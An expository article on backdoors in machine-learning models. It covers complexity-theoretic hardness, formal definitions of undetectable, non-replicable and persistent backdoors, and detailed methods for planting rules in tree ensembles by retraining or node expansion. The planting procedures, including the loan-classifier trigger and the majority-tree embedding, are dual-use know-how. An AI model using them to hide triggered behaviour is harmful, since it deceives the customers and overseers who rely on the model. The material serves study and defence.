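# Hidden backdoors in trained models: is planting one computationally easier than finding it?

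## Backdoors, and what it means for a problem to be computationally hard

A backdoor is a rule that someone plants in a machine-learning model to make it give an answer they chose whenever an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. Inserting the rule is called embedding, or planting. Extraction means recovering both the trigger and the forced answer from the finished model.

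A simple example of a backdoor uses MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. A classifier for these images takes the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and outputs one of the ten digits. Suppose someone makes the classifier output 8 whenever the four pixels at coordinates (24,25), (24,26), (25,25) and (25,26) all have a brightness of at least 1 − ε, for some small number ε. Those pixels lie near the bottom right, where an ordinary image is usually black. A 3 with a small white patch there is classified as an 8, as is any other digit with the patch. The classifier handles images without the patch as usual, so a person who tested it on thousands of ordinary digits would find nothing wrong.

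Anyone involved in making the model could plant such a rule. A company that trains models for customers has the most freedom, since it controls the training procedure and the file it delivers. An outsider who can only add examples to the training data could add digits with the white patch, all labelled 8, so that the model learns the rule during training. Someone who gets access to the model afterwards could edit it directly. The customer usually has to do the checking, but often outsourced the training because it lacked the expertise or computing power.

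*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that has an outside provider train a classifier to approve or refuse loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back, and the classifier passes. Meanwhile, the provider sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which few digits to change, perhaps the last ones of the loan amount, to be sure of approval. The provider does this with a secret backdoor key that can turn any application into a triggered one, so the trigger is not a single patch. Random spot checks are very unlikely to find triggered applications. If one application in a million is triggered, a test on 10,000 random applications misses all of them about 99% of the time.

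How much the bank can find out depends partly on its access. With black-box access it can only submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also gives it the model's full description. Goldwasser and colleagues use both terms for the access of the person checking the model, whereas papers on attacks often use them for the attacker's access.

### How the models produce an answer

A decision tree is a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a constant (is pixel (24,25) brighter than 0.9?), and the result determines which of two nodes the input goes to next. The input eventually reaches a leaf, whose label is the output. Every route from the top of the tree to a leaf is therefore an if-then rule, similar in form to the rule about the white patch.

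A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, consists of many trees and outputs the label with the most votes. Each tree is still easy to read, but the ensemble is harder because its output depends on the combination of leaves that an input reaches, one in each tree. A hundred trees with 50 leaves each have 50¹⁰⁰ combinations, although many of these require contradictory conditions, so no input can reach them.

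A neural network consists of layers of units rather than if-then rules that someone could read. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer gives each label a score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. In a language model, the labels are the possible next pieces of text. Training uses a procedure called gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on some of the training examples. Someone with white-box access to a large network can see billions of these weights but may not be able to interpret them.

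Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is learning theory's standard definition of success for honest training. A learner receives random examples labeled by an unknown rule, and with probability at least 1 − δ it must produce a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. A class of rules is efficiently PAC-learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every rule in the class and every source of examples, in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the examples and the rule. The allowed error leaves room for a backdoor, because a classifier can be wrong on every triggered input and still meet the definition if its total error rate on examples from the source is at most ε.

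### Easy to check, hard to solve

Complexity theorists use "polynomial time" as a technical stand-in for "feasible". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on the slowest input of length n stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that problems requiring exponential time have traditionally been considered intractable. For n = 60, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁸, which would take a machine about 36 years at a billion steps a second. The stand-in is rough, since an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use even for n = 10. Still, most natural problems with polynomial-time algorithms turn out to have ones that are fast enough to use.

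The classic problem with no known polynomial algorithm is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made up of clauses. Each clause joins three variables, or negations of variables, by "or", and the formula is true only if all its clauses are. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives this one:

(P or Q or R) and (not-P or Q or not-R) and (P or not-Q or S) and (not-P or not-R or not-S)

The question is whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes the whole formula true. Setting P and Q to true and R and S to false does, and this is quick to check clause by clause. A satisfying assignment is also easy to find here, because nine of the 16 possible assignments work. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments. Checking one of them is still quick, but nobody knows a method that finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time for every formula that has one.

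NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial time") is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. Everything in P is also in NP. For 3-SAT, the certificate is the satisfying assignment. A suspected backdoor is similar, at least in the digit case. The defender would find it hard to come up with the patch herself, but if someone tells her that a white patch at the bottom right produces an 8, she can paste it onto a few hundred images and look at the outputs.

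Theorists compare two problems using a reduction, a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. For example, 3-SAT reduces to a problem about graphs. The graph has a triangle for each clause, with the clause's three terms at its corners, and a line between any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as P and not-P. If the formula has m clauses, the graph problem is whether one can pick m corners with no line between any two. Each triangle allows only one pick, so a successful choice takes exactly one term from every clause, and the lines between triangles rule out picking both P and not-P. Making the picked terms true therefore satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one term true in each clause, and picking one such term per triangle solves the graph problem.

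A fast method for the graph problem would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT, so the graph problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Showing that a new problem is hard in this way requires translating 3-SAT into it. Translating in the other direction shows only that the new problem is no harder than 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but no one has proved it.

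A fast method for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable would also be enough to find a solution. One sets the first variable to true, checks whether the formula is still satisfiable, switches the variable to false if it is not, and repeats this for the next variable. With backdoors, detection does not guarantee a way to find the trigger, so a defender may be able to tell that a model has been tampered with but not know what the trigger is.

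### Hard sometimes, or hard almost always

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula, but the formulas on which a good algorithm fails could be very rare. Cook points out that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs, which could make cryptography impossible.

Average-case hardness concerns a problem together with a distribution, which specifies how instances are drawn at random. A problem is hard on average in the strong sense that cryptography needs if every efficient algorithm fails on almost all the instances drawn. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains why mean running time is not a good measure of whether an algorithm is efficient on average. Suppose an algorithm needs n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it needs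 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of that length, so the mean is only about n² + 1. On a different type of machine that squares all the running times, the one bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps and the mean rises above 2ⁿ, although the algorithm is still quick on every other input. The complexity theorist Leonid Levin proposed a more robust definition, which allows very slow inputs if they are correspondingly rare. Under this definition, an algorithm is efficient on average if the chance of drawing an input that takes more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ, for some constant c > 0.

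Even for 3-SAT, the average case is poorly understood. The difficulty of a formula with randomly chosen clauses seems to depend heavily on how many clauses it has. Researchers believe that such formulas are hard for some numbers of clauses, but Bogdanov and Trevisan knew of no proof.

Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the embedding procedure, and with it the distribution of backdoored models. A defender who receives one of these models needs to know whether extracting the backdoor is hard on the models that procedure produces.

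### Problems that come with their answers

A planter also needs a way to produce a hard problem together with its solution, which average-case hardness alone does not provide. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, illustrates this with a story about Gauss's schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his gifted pupil in front of the class. To do so, Grouse has to pose a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then present the solution himself.

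Whether Grouse can do this depends on facts about computation that nobody has established. In one possible world, which Impagliazzo calls Heuristica, hard instances of NP problems exist but are hard to find, so Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that takes Gauss a day to solve. In another, Pessiland, Grouse can easily generate problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve them either, because he has no one-way function.

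A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). Grouse can use such a function to win. He picks x in secret, computes y = f(x), and asks the class for an input that produces y. He also needs a one-way function to win. Any method that generates hard problems along with their solutions starts from some random bits, and the map from those bits to the problem must be hard to invert. Otherwise, Gauss could recover the bits and rerun Grouse's method to get the solution.

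A solution hidden in a problem of a hard type can still be easy to find. Suppose Grouse picks a secret assignment of true and false to many variables, then draws random 3-SAT clauses and keeps those that the assignment satisfies. For any three variables, there are eight ways to place the negations, and his rule excludes only the one that makes all three terms false. In the remaining seven, each variable appears four times in the form that his assignment makes true and three times in the other form. With enough clauses, Gauss can recover the secret by counting how often each variable appears with and without a negation, then choosing the value that makes the more common form true. Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, these formulas are easy to solve because the way Grouse planted the solution left a statistical trace.

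Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that no one knows how to derive one-way functions from P ≠ NP, and that some natural strategies for doing so fail under standard conjectures. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, therefore treats a world with P = NP and a world without one-way functions as possible. Cryptographers assume that certain functions are one-way and build on them. Some of the best-supported candidates come from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For certain lattice problems, solving random instances is provably as hard as solving the worst instances of a related problem, but that related problem is not known to be NP-complete.

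The central question about backdoors is whether they fit this pattern, with embedding like generating the problem and extraction like solving it. The planter chooses a secret, such as a trigger or a backdoor key, and runs a procedure that embeds it in a model. The defender has the model and wants to extract the secret. For tree ensembles, there is some support for the comparison, since embedding takes polynomial time and extraction appears to be NP-complete. But NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and Grouse's formulas show how a planter can choose an NP-complete type of problem and still give the secret away. Unlike Grouse, the planter of a backdoor must also keep the model doing its ordinary job. The defender may not need the secret if she can tell that the model is unsafe or disable the backdoor.

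## What makes a good backdoor, and what counts as finding it

Whether planting a backdoor is easier than finding one depends on what the planter and the defender each want to achieve. The planter may only need a backdoor that survives a quick accuracy test, or may want one that no inspection of the model can reveal. The defender may want to find the trigger itself, or may only want to know whether to discard the model.

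### Preservation, verifiability and stealth

For tree ensembles, researchers have studied rules of one simple form. If every feature in a chosen set lies in a given interval, the output is a given label:

(fᵢ ∈ [lᵢ, uᵢ] for every i in G) ⇒ y

Here G is the chosen set of features, lᵢ and uᵢ are the smallest and largest values allowed for feature fᵢ, and y is the forced label. For the white patch on the digits, G contains the four pixels, every interval is [1 − ε, 1], and y is 8. The part to the left of the arrow is the trigger condition.

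Let M be the original classifier, M′ the classifier after embedding, and D a set of ordinary labelled test examples. Let acc(M, D) be the share of D that M labels correctly. An embedding has to meet up to three criteria.

**Preservation** limits the loss of accuracy on ordinary data:

acc(M, D) − acc(M′, D) ≤ α

The planter or the customer has to choose the threshold α. If D contains 10,000 digits and α is 0.005, embedding the backdoor may reduce the number of correct answers by at most 50.

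**Verifiability** concerns triggered inputs. Change each example in D as little as possible so that it meets the trigger condition, give it the label y, and call the resulting set D′. The criterion is then

acc(M′, D′) = 1

The tolerance here is zero, so the backdoored classifier must label every digit with the patch as an 8. The original classifier would probably score about 0.1 on the same set, because roughly a tenth of the digits are 8s.

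**Stealth** means that M and M′ are hard to tell apart. This criterion has no formula. In practice, researchers count an embedding as stealthy if it evades the detection methods they try, so a better method could later detect it.

Preservation and verifiability matter just as much when the embedding is benign. A hospital with few training cases might want to add a doctor's rule to a diagnostic classifier. An engineer might want to guarantee that tiny changes to an input x never alter its label. She can do this with a rule of the same form, where G contains all the features and each interval extends d on either side of the feature's value in x. Both would want the classifier to stay accurate and the rule to work every time, but only an attacker needs stealth, because the hospital and the engineer have no reason to hide the rule.

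Stealth, taken literally, is also the wrong test, because someone who had both M and M′ could compare the two files and see that they differ. A defender normally has one model and nothing to compare it with, and she has to work out what sort of procedure produced it.

### Undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a precise definition, which involves three algorithms:

- Train is the honest procedure. It receives random labelled examples and returns a classifier h, whose two possible outputs are −1 and +1 (for the bank, refuse and approve).
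- Backdoor receives examples from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate receives an input x and the key, and returns a triggered input x′.

Activate may change the input only slightly, and the change must flip the output:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The double bars stand for some measure of distance, such as the number of features that differ. By that measure, the white patch needs γ = 4. The flip has to work for every x in a specified set S, so the definition includes a form of verifiability. If the digit classifier had only the outputs "8" and "other", S would be the set of images that it calls "other", since adding the patch to an image it already calls "8" doesn't change the output.

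This is broader than the rule for tree ensembles. Activate can change each input differently, so triggered inputs need not all share a single pattern. The key can include a full description of h̃, so the changes can also depend on the model.

To define undetectability, imagine a tester who receives one model. A coin toss has decided whether it came from Train or from Backdoor. The tester knows how both procedures work, but does not know the key. She runs some algorithm A on the model, which outputs 1 or 0, and her advantage is

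|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if this advantage is negligible for every polynomial-time A. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ as the planter increases a security parameter n. This parameter plays the same role as key length in encryption, and an input must be longer than n bits to leave room for the trigger. The probabilities range over the random choices that Train and Backdoor make, so the definition describes the models a planter would deliver and does not cover the worst case.

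The strength of the guarantee depends on the tester's access. Black-box undetectability holds only against testers who are limited to queries, while white-box undetectability also holds against testers who can read the model's weights. White-box undetectability implies the black-box kind, because anyone who has the model's description can run it. The reverse is false, because a classifier that checks its inputs for a valid digital signature can look honestly trained to anyone who only queries it, even though the check is visible in its code.

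Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version, statistic-access undetectability, for testers who learn only averages over the data, such as the error rate. These averages may differ by at most ε between Train and Backdoor. Preservation is close to a special case in which the tester sees only accuracy.

Undetectability therefore implies preservation. Suppose a tester draws one fresh labelled example and outputs 1 if the model gets it right. The probability that she outputs 1 is the average accuracy of whichever procedure made the model, so her advantage equals the difference in average accuracy between Train and Backdoor. If the backdoor is undetectable, that difference must be negligible. With more examples, she can reliably detect even a modest gap. For instance, if Train's classifiers are 98% accurate and Backdoor's are 95% accurate, chance moves the accuracy measured on 10,000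 fresh examples by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a tester who uses a cutoff of 96.5% is almost never wrong.

A backdoor can preserve a model's accuracy and still be detectable. The white patch barely lowers accuracy, but a tester who suspects a small white square can look for it using only queries. A 2 × 2 square fits in 729 positions on a 28 × 28 digit image. Testing each position on 100 images takes 72,900 queries, and the patch's position stands out because the model labels all 100 images as 8s.

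*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses a definition that covers all tests, including inefficient ones. Statistical undetectability requires the descriptions of honest and backdoored models to be close in total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any test can achieve with unlimited computing power. If the distance is 0.01, the best possible tester guesses the coin toss correctly 50.5% of the time. Meeting this definition does not imply meeting the one above, because the distance only has to shrink towards zero and can do so too slowly to count as negligible. In the paper's own construction, an efficient tester does gain a slight but non-negligible advantage.

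All of these definitions depend on Train. A backdoor that is undetectable among models from one training procedure may be obvious among models from another, so the result is interesting only to the extent that the honest procedure is realistic. Bogdanov and colleagues object on these grounds to an earlier construction, because even its honest models have to contain obfuscated programs, which are scrambled so that nobody can read them.

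### What the key is worth

Undetectability protects the planter from the defender. It does not guarantee that the key is worth having, or that it will go on working.

The provider in the bank example sells triggered loan applications. A customer who has bought several might try to work out how to make one without paying. If the backdoor is non-replicable, the purchases do not help. The formal definition compares this customer, who has the model and can request triggered versions of polynomially many inputs of her choice, with an outsider who has only the model. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model labels differently. The customer may not use a triggered input she bought, since she could otherwise pair it with another ordinary input nearby and present the pair as new. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every strategy the customer might use, some outsider succeeds nearly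 as often.

The comparison is necessary because a model may have close pairs of inputs with different labels that are unrelated to the backdoor. A definition that required that the customer find no such pair might be impossible to satisfy.

The white patch is replicable, since anyone who sees a triggered digit next to the original can copy the patch. A backdoor can be replicable even if it is white-box undetectable. In one white-box undetectable construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, Activate adds the same list of numbers to every input, so a customer can find the key by subtracting an original input from its triggered version.

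Customers may also continue training a model after delivery, which could destroy the backdoor by accident. A backdoor is persistent if it survives. Goldwasser and colleagues use a strict definition: a network with weights w is persistent for a loss function ℓ (the measure of error that training reduces) if

∇ℓ(w) = 0

The left side is the gradient, which determines how far gradient descent moves each weight. If it is zero, further training changes nothing. They show that any neural network can be rebuilt to have a zero gradient for every loss function without changing its outputs. But such complete persistence could expose the planter, because a customer who tried to adapt the network to new data would find that training had no effect.

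Experimental work uses looser standards. *Robust and Verifiable Information Embedding Attacks to Deep Neural Networks* (Jia, Wang and Gong, 2020) studies a malicious training tool that hides a message in a customer's classifier. The tool generates random-looking inputs from a secret seed and trains the classifier to give them labels that spell out the message. The attacker later regenerates the inputs, queries the deployed classifier with them and reads the message from its answers. To count as robust, the message has to survive post-processing such as fine-tuning (further training) and pruning (deleting some of the weights). The paper tests eight such methods.

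They also call their attack "verifiable", meaning that the attacker can check whether the message she reads back is exactly the one she embedded. She does this by adding a 32-bit checksum, which a randomly corrupted message would pass about one time in four billion. For tree ensembles, verifiability instead concerns whether the model reliably gives the planted output.

The last property, backdoor strength, measures how far the key holder outperforms everyone else. Bogdanov and colleagues define it for a backdoor that works in the opposite direction from the ones so far. Instead of changing an input slightly and flipping the output, the key holder changes the input substantially and leaves the output almost the same. Such a change could, for example, slip a forbidden image past a filter that recognises images by their outputs. Two numbers describe the contest:

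- δ₀ is the distance the key holder can guarantee. For every input, she can produce a different one whose output is at most δ₀ away.
- δ₁ is the distance nobody else can reach. Without the key, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even one pair of distinct inputs whose outputs are at most δ₁ apart.

A backdoor's strength is δ₁/δ₀. If the key holder can bring the outputs within 0.001 of each other and others cannot bring them within 0.1, the strength is 100. Bogdanov and colleagues consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1.

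A backdoor can be undetectable without giving the planter any power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed whether someone without the key could find changes that work equally well. For one of the white-box constructions, someone can do better without the key than with it, so the strength is below 1.

### Four cases that test the definitions

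A digit classifier that always gives the target label, 8, has perfect verifiability, but its accuracy is about 10%, so it fails on preservation. With unbalanced data, such a model can satisfy preservation too. Suppose that 99% of the connections to a network are harmless and an honest intrusion detector is right 99.4% of the time. A detector that calls every connection harmless is right 99% of the time, so with α = 0.005 it meets both preservation and verifiability, even though it never detects an intrusion. Measuring accuracy separately on real attacks would reveal this failure.

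The definition with Train, Backdoor and Activate handles this case better. A constant classifier has no output that Activate could flip, so the set S must be empty. A tester could also spot the classifier by submitting a few recorded attacks. But the size of S still matters, because a backdoor that works for almost no inputs can also satisfy the definition.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Honestly trained neural networks generally have them, and attackers can find them efficiently, so the definition of a backdoor can cover a model in which nobody planted one. Let Backdoor be identical to Train, let the "key" be a description of the finished model, and let Activate be a standard search for adversarial examples. If the search succeeds on every input in S, this counts as a backdoor. It is perfectly undetectable, since the two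 procedures are the same. It is also non-replicable, because an outsider with the model can run the same search without seeing any triggered inputs. Only backdoor strength rules it out, because the key holder can do nothing that others can't, so the strength is at most 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish planted adversarial examples from natural ones in several ways. Anyone might find and exploit a natural adversarial example, but a planted one requires the key. A planter can also add a backdoor to a classifier that would otherwise have no adversarial examples. Suppose the training procedure Train is perfectly robust, meaning that no small change to an input ever flips the output of its classifiers. If a planter has an undetectable backdoor for Train, she can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test can tell this classifier from a robust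 one, so it will pass any efficient robustness test almost as often as the honest classifiers do.

They also argue that planted adversarial examples need much smaller changes than natural ones. In d dimensions, a typical input lies within about √d of a point where the classifier's answer changes, whereas their backdoors need a change of only about dᵉ, where the exponent e can be any small positive number. Ignoring constant factors, for d = 10,000 and e = 1/4 that means 10 instead of 100. But √d is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest natural adversarial example, which may be much closer in a particular model. The construction with strength below 1 shows that this comparison does not establish an advantage for the key holder.

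A planter has to choose a trigger that ordinary inputs rarely contain. Suppose 2% of the digits come from a scanner that leaves a white mark exactly where the patch goes. About nine in ten of these digits are not 8s, and the backdoor mislabels them as 8s. This lowers accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the 0.5-point limit allows.

If nearly all the marked digits in the training data are 8s, perhaps because one office scanned a batch of them, an honestly trained model may instead learn that a white mark means 8. This rule could be identical to a planted one, and anyone who noticed it could exploit it in the same way. It is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because nobody planted it, but examining the model alone cannot reveal that.

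A company may embed a secret in its own model as a watermark, so that it can later prove where the model came from. Jia and colleagues mention watermarking as one use of hidden messages, and Bogdanov and colleagues propose it as a use for their backdoor. With that backdoor, the owner reveals a secret input z, and anyone can then check that the model gives almost the same output on z as on an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have found such an input efficiently. Revealing z gives away the key, so this simple version works only once. The owner can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that she knows z without revealing it.

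The watermark meets every technical requirement for a backdoor, and z would work equally well in an attack. The definitions don't cover who holds the key, what she intends, or whether the customer agreed. A defender who finds a planted rule still has to answer those questions some other way.

### The defender's tasks

"Finding" a backdoor can mean several different things. The table lists five tasks and what else a defender gains by completing each of them.

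| Task | What the defender must produce | What else this gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A verdict, better than a guess, on whether the model carries a backdoor | Nothing about the trigger |
| Elicitation | At least one input that activates the backdoor | Detection, if she can show that the output was planted |
| Extraction | The trigger condition and the output it causes | Detection, if she can show that the rule was planted; removal, if she can check inputs against the condition and reject those that meet it; elicitation, if the condition is easy to satisfy |
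| Recovery of the key | The secret that turns inputs into triggered ones | Elicitation; extraction only if the key also reveals the trigger condition |
| Removal | A working model in which the backdoor has no effect | None of the other four |

For the white patch, the tasks are nearly the same, because someone who knows which four pixels matter has both the trigger condition and the key, and can make as many triggered digits as she likes.

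These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty when the planter uses cryptography. Suppose the provider picks a long random string s, computes y = f(s) with a one-way function f, and adds a line to the bank's classifier that approves the loan if f of the text in the comment field equals y. A programmer at the bank who reads the code can see the trigger condition and the forced output, so detection and extraction are easy. But she cannot produce a triggered application or recover the key s, because either would require inverting f. She can still remove the backdoor without doing either, by deleting the line.

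A defender can also recover a key without learning a trigger condition. If Activate adds the same list of numbers to every input, a defender who knows the list can add it to any input to trigger the backdoor. But she may be unable to tell whether a customer's application is honest or the result of adding the list to another input.

A defender can remove a backdoor without completing any of the other tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input, which can cancel the effect of a small trigger. The defender does not need to know whether the model had a backdoor, and she may not find out afterwards, because the old and new models could differ noticeably only on triggered inputs and she has none to test.

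Eliciting one misclassification does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. An honestly trained digit classifier with 97% accuracy still gets 300 out of 10,000 test digits wrong. If a small change to an input flips the output, the changed input may be a natural adversarial example. A change that makes the classifier label hundreds of different digits as 8s is better evidence, but the defender still needs to know how often honest training would produce a classifier that reacts this way. She could train 100 classifiers herself and test the change on each, but a customer who outsourced the training was trying to avoid that work.

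Extracting a backdoor is a stronger goal than detecting one, as the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues illustrates. The first layer of their network is a table of random weights with m rows and n columns. Planting the backdoor slightly lowers the expected sum of the squared weights, so a tester can compute this sum and suspect a backdoor if it is low. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the expected sum falls from 1,000,000 to about 999,900, but the sums for honest models typically vary by about 1,400. A low sum is therefore very weak evidence of a backdoor, and even overwhelming evidence of this kind would not reveal which secret input the planter had chosen.

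An undetectable backdoor is also hard to extract, provided that the defender can quickly check a proposed rule and that no rule passes the check on an honest model. Under those conditions, any program that efficiently extracted the rule from most backdoored models could be used as a detector. The defender would run it on a model and report a backdoor whenever the answer passed the check. The converse does not follow, because detection could still be easy even if extraction is proven hard.

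The condition about honest models is a real restriction. A loan classifier may have learned from ordinary data to refuse everyone with no income. This rule has the same form as a planted one, with a single feature in G and "refuse" as the forced label, so a program that searches for short rules will return it. Some honest neural networks also contain secrets of the kind a planter would embed, because their weights are random. In those networks, extracting the complete secret correctly would not show that anyone had planted it.

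## Planting and extracting a rule in a tree ensemble

In *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2020), Huang, Zhao and Huang describe two ways to plant a rule in a tree ensemble and a way to extract it. Like the rule for the white patch, it has the form "if every feature in a set G lies in a given interval, the output is the label y."

One planting method adds examples containing the trigger to the training data and retrains the trees, while the other edits the trained trees. Huang and colleagues call these methods "black-box" and "white-box" respectively, based on the planter's access to the model.

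### Which paths a triggered input can take

Both methods start with a single tree. Every path from the root to a leaf has one of three relations to the rule:

- **No shared feature:** the path never tests a feature in G.
- **Consistent:** the path tests at least one feature in G, and an input can satisfy both the path's comparisons and the trigger condition.
- **Inconsistent:** the path tests at least one feature in G, and its comparisons rule out the trigger condition.

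A triggered input can never follow a path that is inconsistent with the rule, so if all the other paths end in y, the tree labels every triggered input y. Huang and colleagues call any of these other paths "unlearned" if it ends in a different label. Planting the rule requires eliminating all the unlearned paths.

Their worked example uses Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements from three species called setosa, versicolor and virginica. The rule to plant is

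(sepal width = 2.5 and petal width = 0.7) ⇒ versicolor

The original tree has eight paths. Five of them are inconsistent with the rule because they require a petal width above 1.55 or more. These are the other three:

| Comparisons on the path | Label | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Petal length ≤ 2.6 | Setosa | No shared feature |
| Petal length > 2.6 and ≤ 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.65 | Versicolor | Consistent |
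| Petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55 | Virginica | Consistent |

The tree already labels triggered flowers with medium-length petals as versicolor, so only the setosa and virginica paths in the table are unlearned. Changing both labels to versicolor would make the rule work, but the tree would then never predict setosa, because no other path ends in that label. The planter therefore needs a way to separate triggered flowers from ordinary ones on the same path.

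### Planting by retraining

In the retraining method, the planter picks a random training example that follows an unlearned path. She changes it as little as possible to meet the trigger condition, gives it the label y, and adds it to the training data. For the setosa path, she might take a flower with a petal length of 1.4, change its sepal width to 2.5 and its petal width to 0.7, and label it versicolor. After doing this for each unlearned path, she retrains the tree and sorts the new paths. She repeats this until no unlearned paths remain or she reaches a fixed limit on rounds.

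The retrained Iris tree first checks whether the petal width is at most 0.65 and, if so, labels the flower setosa. Any flower with a petal width above 0.65 and up to 1.05 is now labeled versicolor, whatever its other measurements. The planted rule works, but it no longer depends on sepal width. The tree has learned a broader rule than the intended one, which makes the original rule harder to recover.

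Sorting the paths and retraining the tree both take polynomial time, and the limit on rounds keeps the total polynomial, but the method isn't guaranteed to succeed. A few new examples can change a decision tree's structure considerably and create new unlearned paths, so Huang and colleagues could not prove that the process always eliminates them all. They treat retraining as a baseline for their second method.

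### Planting by expanding a node

In the second method, the planter inserts new comparisons into the tree. Suppose the rule requires a feature f to be close to some value b. Just above a chosen node, she adds two comparisons and a leaf:

1. If f ≤ b − ε, the input continues to the old node.
2. Otherwise, if f ≤ b + ε, the input goes to a new leaf labelled y.
3. Otherwise, the input continues to the old node.

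Inputs with f outside this narrow interval get the same answer as before. An unlearned path through the node becomes three paths. One ends in y, and the other two are inconsistent with the rule because they require f to be outside the interval.

In the Iris tree, the planter can make these changes at the ends of the two unlearned paths. For example, the planter could replace the "setosa" leaf with a test that predicts "versicolor" if the petal width is within ε of 0.7 and otherwise "setosa". The planter would add a similar test before the "virginica" leaf.

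In a larger tree, inserting the comparisons higher up is more efficient. The planter starts at the leaf of an unlearned path and moves towards the root. She can continue as long as every path through the current node is unlearned and at least one feature in G is untested below it. She then chooses one of these nodes at random, along with one of the untested features, and expands the node, which fixes every path through it. In the experiments, the average MNIST tree had 3,130 unlearned paths, but the planter needed only 3.6 expansions to fix them all.

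The restrictions on the choice of node prevent two problems. If an inconsistent path passed through the node, the expansion could change how the tree handles ordinary inputs. If the tree tested the same feature again further down, the new comparisons could contradict the old ones. If all the additions were made at the leaves, a defender could easily prune them away.

Each unlearned path changes only once and gains at most two comparisons, so the tree becomes at most two levels deeper. The method takes polynomial time because every expansion fixes at least one unlearned path, so there are at most as many expansions as there were unlearned paths at the start. While any unlearned path remains, the planter can always make another expansion, because the leaf of an unlearned path always meets the conditions. Unlike retraining, node expansion therefore guarantees that the finished tree gives every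 triggered input the label y.

Each expansion tests only one feature of the rule, which can reduce a single tree's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the new comparisons in the Iris tree test sepal width, the tree classifies any flower that reaches them with a sepal width of 2.5 as versicolor, even if its petal width is far from 0.7.

### Why a bare majority of the trees is enough

An ensemble reduces this overhead because the planter can spread the rule across many trees. With n trees, she alters q = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 of them, or 101 out of 200. Each altered tree contains the condition for only one feature, such as a single pixel. A triggered input meets the conditions for all the features, so all 101 altered trees vote for y, which is a majority regardless of how the other 99 vote.

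An ordinary input is unlikely to get the wrong label from that many trees. Suppose the rule involves three pixels and the planter divides the 101 trees evenly among them. A handwritten 3 that has the right brightness in only one of those pixels gets the wrong label from about 34 trees, which leaves 166 that can still vote for 3. Huang and colleagues argue that few ordinary inputs will meet the conditions in enough trees at once, but they do not prove that accuracy is always preserved.

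Planting in the whole ensemble still takes polynomial time, since the planter just repeats the procedure for q trees.

The majority argument relies on the trees having equal votes. If an ensemble predicts a number by averaging its trees' outputs, the planter has to alter every tree. Gradient-boosted trees, such as those made by XGBoost, add up scores instead of counting votes, so controlling a bare majority may not be enough. Huang and colleagues say their methods also apply to boosted trees, but they tested them on random forests.

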